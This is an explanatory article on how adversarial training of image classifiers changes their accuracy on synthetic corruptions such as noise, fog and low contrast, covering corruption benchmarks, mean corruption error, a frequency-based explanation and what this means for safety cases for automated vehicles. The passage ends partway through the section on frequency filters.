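# Adversarial training's mixed effects on robustness to natural corruptions and distribution shift

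## What are adversarial training, image corruptions and operational design domains?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to withstand small changes to its input that are designed to cause errors. A classifier trained this way usually handles noisy or blurred pictures better than one with ordinary training, but it can do worse in fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) examined what distinguishes the conditions where this training helps from those where it hurts. The answer matters to makers of automated vehicles, among others, because they must state where their systems work safely and support that statement with tests.

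### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

A neural network that classifies photographs accurately can fail on copies that look the same to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes such adversarial examples as inputs that are almost indistinguishable from natural data but that the network gets wrong. An attacker who can inspect the network's inner workings can produce them systematically, because the calculus used to train the network also shows which pixel changes would most increase its error.

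To a computer, an image $x$ is a list of numbers, one for the intensity of each colour at each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a second list, the perturbation $\delta$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, counts the attack as successful if the classifier's answer for $x+\delta$ differs from the correct label $y$ and $\delta$ belongs to a set $\Delta$ of allowed perturbations. Researchers keep the perturbations in $\Delta$ small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so that any answer other than $y$ is a mistake.

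"Small" needs a measure, and two are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The training budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation allowed during adversarial training, and it is hard to interpret without the norm used to measure it. Croce and colleagues use test limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories. Image files store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels.

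Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the attacker may instead change a single value by half its range, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moving each by a little over two levels. Shifting every value by the full eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over this limit, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Adversarial accuracy is the share it gets right under attack within a stated budget, which need not be the budget used in training. Croce and colleagues point out that computing adversarial accuracy exactly is generally intractable, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and report the resulting accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy, since a better attack might lower it.

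### The training objective and projected gradient descent

Standard training, in which a network learns from ordinary images, adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make a quantity called the loss small on average. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is high when the network assigns low probability to the correct label. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

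$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right], \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which the training images come, $d$ is the number of values in an image, and $p$ is 2 or ∞, depending on the norm. The maximum inside the brackets represents an attack on the current network, and the minimum outside represents training the network to resist it. Mądry and colleagues, who studied adversarial training in this form, stressed that if the loss is small for every perturbation in $\Delta$, no allowed attack can succeed. The objective does not guarantee anything about changes outside $\Delta$.

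Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent, because the attacker wants to increase the loss. For each training image, it runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a small random perturbation to the image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The gradient gives, for each value, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises.
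3. Take a step of size α. With an ℓ∞ budget, every value moves by α in the direction of its gradient's sign. With an ℓ2 budget, the algorithm scales the whole gradient to length one and moves α along it.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of the original; for ℓ2 it means shortening the perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer. Values must also stay between 0 and 1.
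5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In the ℓ∞ case one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. The training program then gives the network the perturbed image with its original, correct label and updates the weights in the ordinary way. The next batch of images meets a slightly different network, and the attack starts afresh.

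On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. The steps total 14 levels, so a value can still reach the limit even if the random start moved it up to 6 levels in the wrong direction.

Updating the weights on one adversarial image per example does not obviously lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient at the true worst-case image gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They relied on the observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

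With seven attack steps, the method needs eight gradient computations per update, while standard training needs one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs fewer because it takes a single ℓ∞ step of size ε. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) report in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that FGSM training takes about twice as much computation as standard training. They also note that it is known to suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to PGD. At small ε, FGSM training does about as well as multi-step training.

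Engineers had long trained classifiers on altered images, such as shifted or mirrored copies. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) distinguishes this practice from its own early form of adversarial training, because the usual alterations are ones the designer expects to occur in the test set, whereas adversarial perturbations produce inputs that are unlikely to arise naturally. Any gain in accuracy on noisy or blurred photographs, or loss on foggy ones, is therefore a side effect of adversarial training.

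### Corruption benchmarks and the mean corruption error

Most tests of those side effects use two benchmarks from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation images that software has degraded in 15 ways, each at five severities. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to CIFAR-10. Researchers call these synthetic degradations common corruptions.

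| Family | Corruptions, with what they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (the discrete nature of light); impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus blur (an image out of focus); frosted-glass blur (a frosted window); motion blur (a fast-moving camera); zoom blur (a camera closing rapidly on an object) |
| Weather | Snow; frost (ice crystals on a lens or window); fog; brightness (the intensity of daylight) |
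| Digital | Contrast (lighting and the colour of the object); elastic transformation (stretching of small regions); pixelation (enlarging a low-resolution image); JPEG compression |

The corruption families are loose groupings. Brightness is in the weather family and contrast is in the digital family, although Hendrycks and Dietterich linked both to lighting. Adversarially trained models have had the most trouble with fog and contrast, which are also in different families, so a study that reports only family averages can obscure this weakness.

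The fog is also simulated. An algorithm generates a different cloudy pattern for each photograph and blends it in, whatever the weather was when the photograph was taken. ImageNet photographs have no distance data, so the pattern cannot thicken with distance as real fog does. The five severity levels are software settings and do not correspond to metres of visibility.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the benchmark's own corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. They supplied one extra corruption per family for experimentation. Adversarial training is consistent with this request because it does not use the benchmark's corruptions.

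Corruption accuracy, the simplest summary, is accuracy averaged over all corruption types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred a different score. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a classifier's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early and comparatively weak neural network. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and the mean corruption error (mCE) are

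$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Papers usually print the result as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, in which case the score becomes the plain average error. But the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking, because each of a classifier's errors is divided by the baseline's error on the same corruption. Suppose there are only two corruptions, noise and fog. A baseline with errors of 80% in noise and 60% in fog gives fog more weight, while one with errors of 50% and 80% gives noise more weight. A classifier that does well in fog but poorly in noise could therefore rank above a rival under the first baseline and below it under the second.

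| | Error in noise | Error in fog | Plain average | Score against P | Score against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 58.3 | 65.0 |
| Classifier B | 30% | 52% | 41% | 62.1 | 62.5 |

Classifier A has the lower mCE when P is the baseline, but classifier B does when Q is, because Q's high error on fog gives fog errors less weight. mCEs are comparable only if they use the same baseline figures and the same way of preparing the images, and researchers have not always used the same ones. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that slightly different pipelines are in use for ImageNet-C, and gives the plain average error beside the mCE.

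Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which first subtracts the classifier's and AlexNet's errors on clean images from their errors on corrupted images. It measures how much performance falls when images are corrupted. A classifier with mediocre clean accuracy can score well because it has less accuracy to lose. This matters for adversarial training, which often lowers clean accuracy.

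### Attacks, synthetic corruptions and changes of dataset

Adversarial accuracy is a worst-case measure, because the attacker knows the classifier and picks the most harmful perturbation within the budget for each image. Corruption accuracy is an average over degradations, such as fog, that don't depend on the classifier. These degradations aren't limited to the budget, and Kireev and colleagues observed that common corruptions typically lie very far from the clean image in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. A classifier may therefore withstand every perturbation of up to eight pixel levels and still fail on a grey haze that shifts most of the image by fifty.

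A third kind of change comes from collecting new photographs instead of altering existing ones. They may be taken with other cameras, in another country or season, or selected by other rules, and the resulting dataset differs from the training set in many ways that nobody has listed. "Distribution shift" means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, so it includes synthetic corruptions. In reviewing earlier work, Kireev and colleagues nevertheless kept synthetic shifts separate from real ones, because an improvement on synthetic corruptions does not necessarily carry over to newly collected photographs. Researchers often compare models on datasets of new photographs using effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts.

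### Operational design domains, safety claims and assurance cases

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended), which governs the approval of automated driving systems (ADS), defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function". The definition mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. The manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries, and the vehicle must be able to recognise conditions including rain, snow, light intensity, and fog or mist. When it reaches a boundary, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop.

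The same regulation distinguishes hazards caused by a malfunction from those that arise when nothing is broken. The second kind includes missed detections and disturbances such as fog and sunlight. A classifier that misreads a sign in haze is an example, since its hardware and software may be working as built.

In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at an oblique angle. The operational design domain (ODD) should then describe the lighting conditions, and the developer may have to narrow it if they cannot show sufficient safety within it. Hawkins also warns that developers may not examine a condition missing from the description, which may then become an unanticipated hazard.

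A safety claim is a statement about a system's safe behaviour, normally within its ODD. An assurance case is a structured document that supports such claims with argument and evidence, and engineers call it a safety case when its subject is safety. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the manufacturer uses the case to demonstrate that it has identified and mitigated the hazards and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists simulation,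 track tests and trials on real roads as the sources of evidence.

Suppose a company builds a camera-based classifier that reads traffic signs and specifies it for daylight and light fog. Its ODD consists of those two conditions plus the roads and country where the vehicle will run. One safety claim might be that, within this ODD, the classifier misreads speed-limit signs too rarely to create an unreasonable risk. The assurance case would split that claim into one part for clear daylight and one for light fog, and attach test results to each. Before any test could support the fog part, the company would have to define "light", for instance as a minimum visibility in metres.

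If the company has used adversarial training, it may also want to cite a high adversarial accuracy. That figure is evidence about how the classifier handles small, deliberate changes to the pixels. It supports the fog part of the case only with the further premise that a classifier that withstands the worst small perturbations will also withstand ordinary bad weather.

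## Which corruptions do adversarially trained models handle better, and which worse?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that, on CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training raised accuracy on noisy and pixelated images and on some kinds of blur, but lowered it on foggy and low-contrast images.

### Fifteen corruptions on CIFAR-10-C

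Ford and colleagues compared a standard network with one that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and released publicly. Yin and colleagues used a different standard network but evidently the same adversarially trained one, because its accuracies in the two papers agree to within 0.1 points on every corruption. Both groups also replaced Gaussian noise and frost, two of the benchmark's usual 15 corruptions, with the spare corruptions speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas, and Gaussian blur, which is smooth and even.

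The figures below come from Yin and colleagues' appendix and are averages over the five severities. The error ratio is the adversarially trained network's error rate divided by the standard network's, so a ratio below 1 means the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors. Changes and ratios are calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training | Change in points | Error ratio |
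|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 | 0.46 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 | 0.53 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | +14.5 | 0.68 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | +12.1 | 0.55 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% | +11.4 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | +9.4 | 0.66 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | +5.3 | 0.73 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 82.8% | +2.3 | 0.88 |
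| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | −0.3 | 1.02 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | −1.0 | 1.07 |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | −2.5 | 1.17 |
| Elastic transformation | 86.0% | 81.8% | −4.3 | 1.30 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 | 1.30 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 | 2.55 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 | 2.73 |
| **Average of the 15** | 77.3% | 81.0% | +3.7 | 1.08 |
| **Clean images** | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 | |

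Adversarial training raises accuracy on eight corruptions and lowers it on seven. The largest gains are on corruptions that the standard network handled badly. On glass blur, for example, the standard network classified little more than half the images correctly, and adversarial training cut the errors by more than half.

Where the adversarially trained network does worse, the cause is usually that it is 9 points less accurate on clean images. Brightening the images lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for the standard network, but it still finishes almost 8 points behind. The gap is also smaller than on clean images for snow, elastic transformation, contrast, motion blur and defocus blur. Fog is the exception, lowering accuracy by 6.3 points for the standard network and 14.6 for the adversarially trained one, so here adversarial training made the classifier more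 sensitive to the corruption itself.

The measured loss on contrast depends on which standard network is the baseline. Ford and colleagues' standard network scored 92.2% on contrast, and Yin and colleagues' scored 82.3%, although both have the same architecture. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 15 points relative to the first network and by 5 relative to the second. The two networks scored almost the same on fog, 90.4% and 90.0%, so the size of the fog loss is much better established than that of the contrast loss.

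### Why noise improves

The gains on noise have a geometric explanation, which Ford and colleagues worked out for a linear classifier. Such a classifier has a flat decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes from one category to another. Take an image at distance $d$ from the boundary and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is itself a normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate $\mu$ is the probability that it exceeds $d$, which gives

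$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the boundary at a distance of about 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies much further from the original, at about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, because the noise has 3,072 directions to spread into and only one of them leads to the boundary.

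Moving a linear classifier's boundary away from an image makes the classifier more robust to small attacks and reduces its errors on noisy copies of the image. Real networks have curved boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on several networks, most test images lay close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise needed to raise the error rate to 1%.

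The argument applies to random noise that changes each pixel independently. Fog, however, changes whole regions of an image together. Ford and colleagues wrote that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise, and they left it for future work. Yin and colleagues start from this gap, and their explanation depends on how fine or coarse a corruption's changes are.

Adversarial training does not always help with noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues released did worse than the standard one. Its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the standard network, in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 27.5%, compared with 81.4%, when Ford and colleagues added "pepper" noise. Earlier work had suggested that this network resists small attacks because it learned to threshold the pixel values,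 which removes small ℓ∞ changes to nearly black-and-white digits but does not protect against larger changes.

### Fog and contrast at each severity

Averaging over five severities understates the fog and contrast losses at the highest severities. Ford and colleagues also reported the accuracies for each severity.

| Severity | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarial | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarial |
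|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 84.7% | 94.2% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 79.2% | 93.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 68.4% | 92.5% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 44.2% | 85.7% | 55.3% |

At severity 1, the adversarially trained network trails the standard network by about 8 points in both fog and low contrast, roughly the same gap as on clean images. At severity 5, it trails by 32 points in fog and 30 at low contrast. It misclassifies more than half of the images in severity 5 fog, compared with fewer than a quarter for the standard network.

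The adversarially trained network also starts to fail in lighter fog. Between severities 1 and 3 it loses more than 7 points, while the standard network loses less than 1. A developer who tested only the standard network might wrongly conclude that moderate fog wouldn't harm the adversarially trained one.

Training on images with random Gaussian noise has the same side effect. Ford and colleagues also trained networks this way, and the one trained with noise of up to 0.1 in standard deviation reached 38.0% accuracy at the highest fog severity and 19.4% at the highest contrast severity, both lower than the adversarially trained network's. Its average accuracy on the 15 corruptions was 81.2%, slightly higher than the adversarially trained network's 80.9%.

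### Why average accuracy improves while mCE worsens

Ford and colleagues reported that adversarial training improves performance on the overall benchmark because it raises average accuracy, which goes from 77.3% to 81.0% in Yin and colleagues' figures. But Yin and colleagues computed an mCE of 108 for the adversarially trained network, against a baseline of 100 for the standard network. On the same images, the adversarially trained network therefore looks better than the standard one by average accuracy but worse by mCE.

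The disagreement comes from dividing by the baseline's error. Shot noise and fog show how it works:

$$\text{shot noise: } \frac{100 - 82.75}{100 - 67.73} = \frac{17.25}{32.27} \approx 0.53 \qquad\qquad \text{fog: } \frac{100 - 72.63}{100 - 89.97} = \frac{27.37}{10.03} \approx 2.73$$

Adversarial training raises accuracy on shot noise by 15.0 points and lowers it in fog by 17.3, so the two changes nearly cancel in average accuracy. In the mCE, the shot noise gain lowers the sum of error ratios by 0.47, while the fog loss raises it by 1.73, almost four times as much, because the standard network made so few errors in fog.

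Brightness has an even more disproportionate effect. Its loss of 7.9 points adds 1.55 to the sum, while the gain of 23.4 points on glass blur subtracts only 0.54. A ratio can fall by at most 1, when the classifier makes no errors, but it can rise by much more when the baseline's error is small.

The error ratios in the table sum to 16.24, and dividing by 15 gives the mCE of 1.08, or 108. Fog and brightness account for the whole deterioration. The ratios for the other 13 corruptions average 0.84, which would be a clear improvement. Most of the effect of brightness comes from the network's lower clean accuracy, so part of the poor mCE has little to do with corruptions.

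The mCE also depends on the baseline. Dividing by the errors of Ford and colleagues' standard network, which was much better on contrast, gives an mCE of about 114 for the same adversarially trained network.

Average accuracy is the chance of a correct answer if every corruption and severity is equally common. The mCE is the typical factor by which errors grew or shrank, so it is more sensitive to new errors in conditions that used to be easy. A developer checking whether adversarial training has broken something that worked may therefore prefer the mCE, but neither number shows that fog is the problem.

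### What family averages hide

Kireev and colleagues trained a smaller network with a much smaller budget, 0.1 in ℓ2, which they had chosen because it gave the best corruption accuracy. They wrote that adversarial training helped for each corruption type, meaning each family. They also acknowledged that accuracy fell in fog and at low contrast, and their appendix has the figures. Grouping those figures by the benchmark's families gives this:

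| Family | Standard training | Adversarial training | Largest loss within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9% | 81.6% | none |
| Blur | 74.8% | 83.2% | none |
| Weather | 86.3% | 85.8% | fog, 88.5% to 77.5% |
| Digital | 79.2% | 82.6% | contrast, 76.4% to 63.5% |

Averaging hides losses most clearly in the digital family, where accuracy falls by 13 points on contrast but rises by 13 on pixelation and 11 on JPEG compression, so the average still rises by more than 3 points. In the weather family, gains of 6 points on frost and 4 on snow offset most of an 11-point loss on fog, but the average still falls by about half a point. The claim of a gain in every family therefore doesn't quite hold under Hendrycks and Dietterich's grouping of the corruptions.

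Kireev and colleagues' network nevertheless did much better overall than the one Mądry and colleagues released, beating its standard counterpart on 12 of 15 corruptions and losing only on fog, contrast and, by 1.3 points, brightness. Average accuracy rose from 74.6% to 83.4%, and the error ratios give an mCE of about 80, so both measures show an improvement despite the losses on fog and contrast. The comparison of training budgets considers how much of the difference between the two networks the budget explains.

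More recent papers tend to report only averages. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares several adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C by severity and overall, but pools all 19 corruption types (the standard 15 plus four extra). Its method improves average accuracy by 0.57% over the runner-up, ordinary adversarial training. With an average gain that small, accuracy on fog could still have risen or fallen a lot. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) uses "mean corruption error" to mean a plain average of error rates, with no baseline.

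A brief search found no per-corruption results from 2025 or 2026 for adversarially trained classifiers. The detailed evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and mostly covers small images and convolutional networks.

### ImageNet: contrast falls sharply, and noise is less clear

The evidence on larger photographs is more limited than it may seem. Yin and colleagues mention in their introduction that Ford and colleagues reported similar results on ImageNet-C, but those results were for networks trained on random noise. Ford and colleagues said they could not study adversarial training on ImageNet because nobody had released a robust model for it, and Yin and colleagues' ImageNet table does not include an adversarially trained network either. Ford and colleagues did note that Hendrycks and Dietterich had seen an improvement from adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset.

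In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet-C to test robust ImageNet models from three earlier papers. According to Kireev and colleagues, these models showed no benefit over standard training, but they objected that such comparisons use published models without adjusting the training budget to suit corruptions.

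In their own experiments on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet category, ℓ2 training with a tuned budget raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. The tuned network was slightly worse than the standard one at the two mildest severities and slightly better at the other three, by 2.5 points at the most severe. They did not break these results down by corruption, so the average gain could include losses on fog and contrast like those on CIFAR-10-C.

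*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) reports accuracy on individual distortions, though not on ImageNet-C. The study used test images from earlier work that compared networks with people, including a set from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018). The images belong to 16 everyday categories and are distorted in several ways at several strengths. The study compared a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with two adversarially trained versions, averaging each network's accuracy over the strengths at which people still scored above 20%.

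| ResNet-50 | Contrast | Uniform noise | Colour removed or kept | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83.6% | 38.0% | 97.2% | 54.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 32.1% | 26.1% | 92.8% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 29.3% | 26.3% | 91.3% | 53.1% |
| People | 66.1% | 55.4% | 88.7% | |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by more than 50 points, a far larger drop than on CIFAR-10-C. The standard network outperformed people on these images, while both adversarially trained versions scored less than half as well as people. Accuracy fell by only 4 to 6 points in the colour test, which suggests that lower accuracy on ordinary images explains only a small part of the drop on low-contrast images. Gavrikov and colleagues found comparable drops in a shallower and a wider convolutional network, from 71.9% to 27.5% and from 82.4% to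 35.6% with ℓ2 training. Yet the average over all their tests changed by only 1.5 points, because adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on other tests, especially on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

The fall on uniform noise, from 38% to 26%, is harder to interpret because it conflicts with the noise gains on CIFAR-10-C and with Ford and colleagues' geometric argument. One possible explanation is that Geirhos and colleagues reduced each photograph's contrast before adding noise, to keep strong noise from pushing many pixel values past pure black or pure white. The test would then partly measure performance at low contrast, where the adversarially trained networks are weakest. Gavrikov and colleagues do not describe the image preparation, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

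Another possible reason is that robustness to one kind of noise need not carry over to another. Geirhos and colleagues found that training networks directly on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make them robust to uniform noise, or vice versa. Rusak and colleagues later showed, however, that properly tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise helps on corruptions a network has not seen. The uniform-noise result is a reason to test noise on larger images separately, but it is weak evidence that adversarial training harms robustness to noise in general.

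### How JPEG storage can reverse a result

Anyone who fills these gaps with ImageNet-C will have to choose between two versions of the benchmark. The public version consists of JPEG files, so each image went through lossy compression after it was corrupted. Researchers can also apply the corruptions in memory, which means running the corruption software themselves and passing the result directly to the classifier. Ford and colleagues found that this choice can greatly affect accuracy, even though people can barely see the difference between the two sets of images. One network trained on Gaussian noise correctly classified 57% of images under the most severe Gaussian noise when they applied it in memory, but 10% when they used the JPEG files.

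For fog and contrast, the choice even changed the direction of the effect. The table shows how many points of accuracy noise training added or removed, relative to a standard network.

| Severity | Fog, in memory | Fog, JPEG files | Contrast, in memory | Contrast, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | +1.6 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 2 | −3.4 | +1.2 | −2.8 | +1.7 |
| 3 | −5.8 | +0.1 | −6.3 | +0.4 |
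| 4 | −6.8 | −0.7 | −13.4 | −3.1 |
| 5 | −11.4 | −2.5 | −6.9 | −1.3 |

Noise training hurts at every severity when the corruptions are applied in memory. On the JPEG files, it appears to help slightly at the three mildest severities and do modest harm at the other two. Ford and colleagues attributed the difference to compression artefacts.

This probably happens because the JPEG images are corrupted by both fog and compression. At fog severity 1, the standard network loses 5.9 points when the images are stored as JPEGs, while the noise-trained network loses only 2.2. Noise training makes a network better at handling compressed images, and at mild severities this benefit is larger than the harm it does in fog. As the fog thickens, the harm grows until it outweighs the benefit.

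CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its publishers distributed the images as uncompressed arrays, so storage does not affect the fog and contrast losses measured on it. Ford and colleagues measured the reversal on ImageNet-C only for noise training, but adversarial training also improves accuracy on JPEG-compressed images, from 80.1% to 85.4% in Yin and colleagues' results. The JPEG version of ImageNet-C could therefore hide a loss in light fog after adversarial training, and a developer looking for such a loss should apply the corruptions in memory.

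## Does the frequency content of a corruption explain the pattern?

Fog and low contrast change an image smoothly over large areas, whereas noise changes each pixel separately. Yin and colleagues proposed that this difference determines whether adversarial training helps or hurts. Their hypothesis fits the results on small images well, especially for noise. It explains the losses in fog less well, because some networks depend mostly on coarse image content and still handle fog as well as a standard network.

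### How an image splits into low and high frequencies

Any image can be written exactly as a sum of striped wave patterns. In a row of 32 pixels, the slowest wave brightens and darkens once across the row, and the fastest alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. In a two-dimensional image, the waves run in many directions. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is and where its peaks fall.

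The low-frequency waves in an image vary slowly across it and carry its broad layout, such as a pale sky above dark ground. High-frequency waves vary quickly and carry edges, fur and grain. Frequency zero is the image's average brightness. A spectrum is a square map of the waves' strengths, usually with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

Most of the strength in a photograph is at low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues classify corruptions as high- or low-frequency relative to photographs. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency and therefore has far more fine variation than a photograph. Blur removes fine detail, so it changes mainly high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast change mostly low frequencies.

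### The low-frequency reliance hypothesis

A network can classify images using low or high frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. The networks reached over 30% accuracy on images that kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour. They reached over 50% on images that kept only high frequencies, in which a person can see almost nothing.

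Standard training teaches a model to use faint detail whenever that detail predicts the label. Adversarial training makes faint detail unreliable, because an attacker who can shift each pixel value by 8 levels can erase or reverse a fine pattern only a few levels strong, but can barely alter the much stronger contrast between a dark animal and a bright background.

Yin and colleagues hypothesised that adversarial training, like training on Gaussian noise, makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. Such a network should tolerate noise and blur, which mostly damage high frequencies, but do worse on fog and low contrast, which alter low frequencies.

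### Fourier heat maps and noise limited to a band

To test the hypothesis, Yin and colleagues measured how networks respond to one wave at a time. Let $U_{i,j}$ be an image that contains a single wave, scaled to an ℓ2 length of one, where the position $(i,j)$ in the spectrum gives the wave's frequency and direction. For each test image $X$ they computed

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

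where $v$ sets the strength of the wave and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. They treated each colour channel separately. The network's error rate on these images sets the colour of the point $(i,j)$, and repeating the test for every wave produces a Fourier heat map, a picture of which frequencies confuse the network.

On CIFAR-10 they used a strength of 4 and 1,000 test images. Spreading that strength over the 1,024 pixels of one colour channel typically changes each pixel by about 32 levels, four times the change used in adversarial training. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies, but it also shrank the small region of low error at the centre of the map, where the frequencies are lowest. They described this loss as subtle.

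The loss was larger when neighbouring waves were combined. In these tests, random noise was filtered to a chosen band of frequencies and always rescaled to an ℓ2 length of 8 per channel. With noise confined to a 3 × 3 square at the centre of the spectrum, where frequencies are lowest, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either the adversarially trained network or a network trained on Gaussian noise. With high-frequency noise, both of those networks did far better than the standard one. Since the amount of noise was fixed, only its frequency can account for the reversal.

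### Low-pass and high-pass filters in front of a network

A heat map shows an association between adversarial training and low-frequency sensitivity. Yin and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly, by training networks with a fixed filter in front of them. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies at the centre of the spectrum, and a high-pass filter removes them. If the hypothesis is right, a low-pass filter alone should reproduce the pattern of gains and losses.

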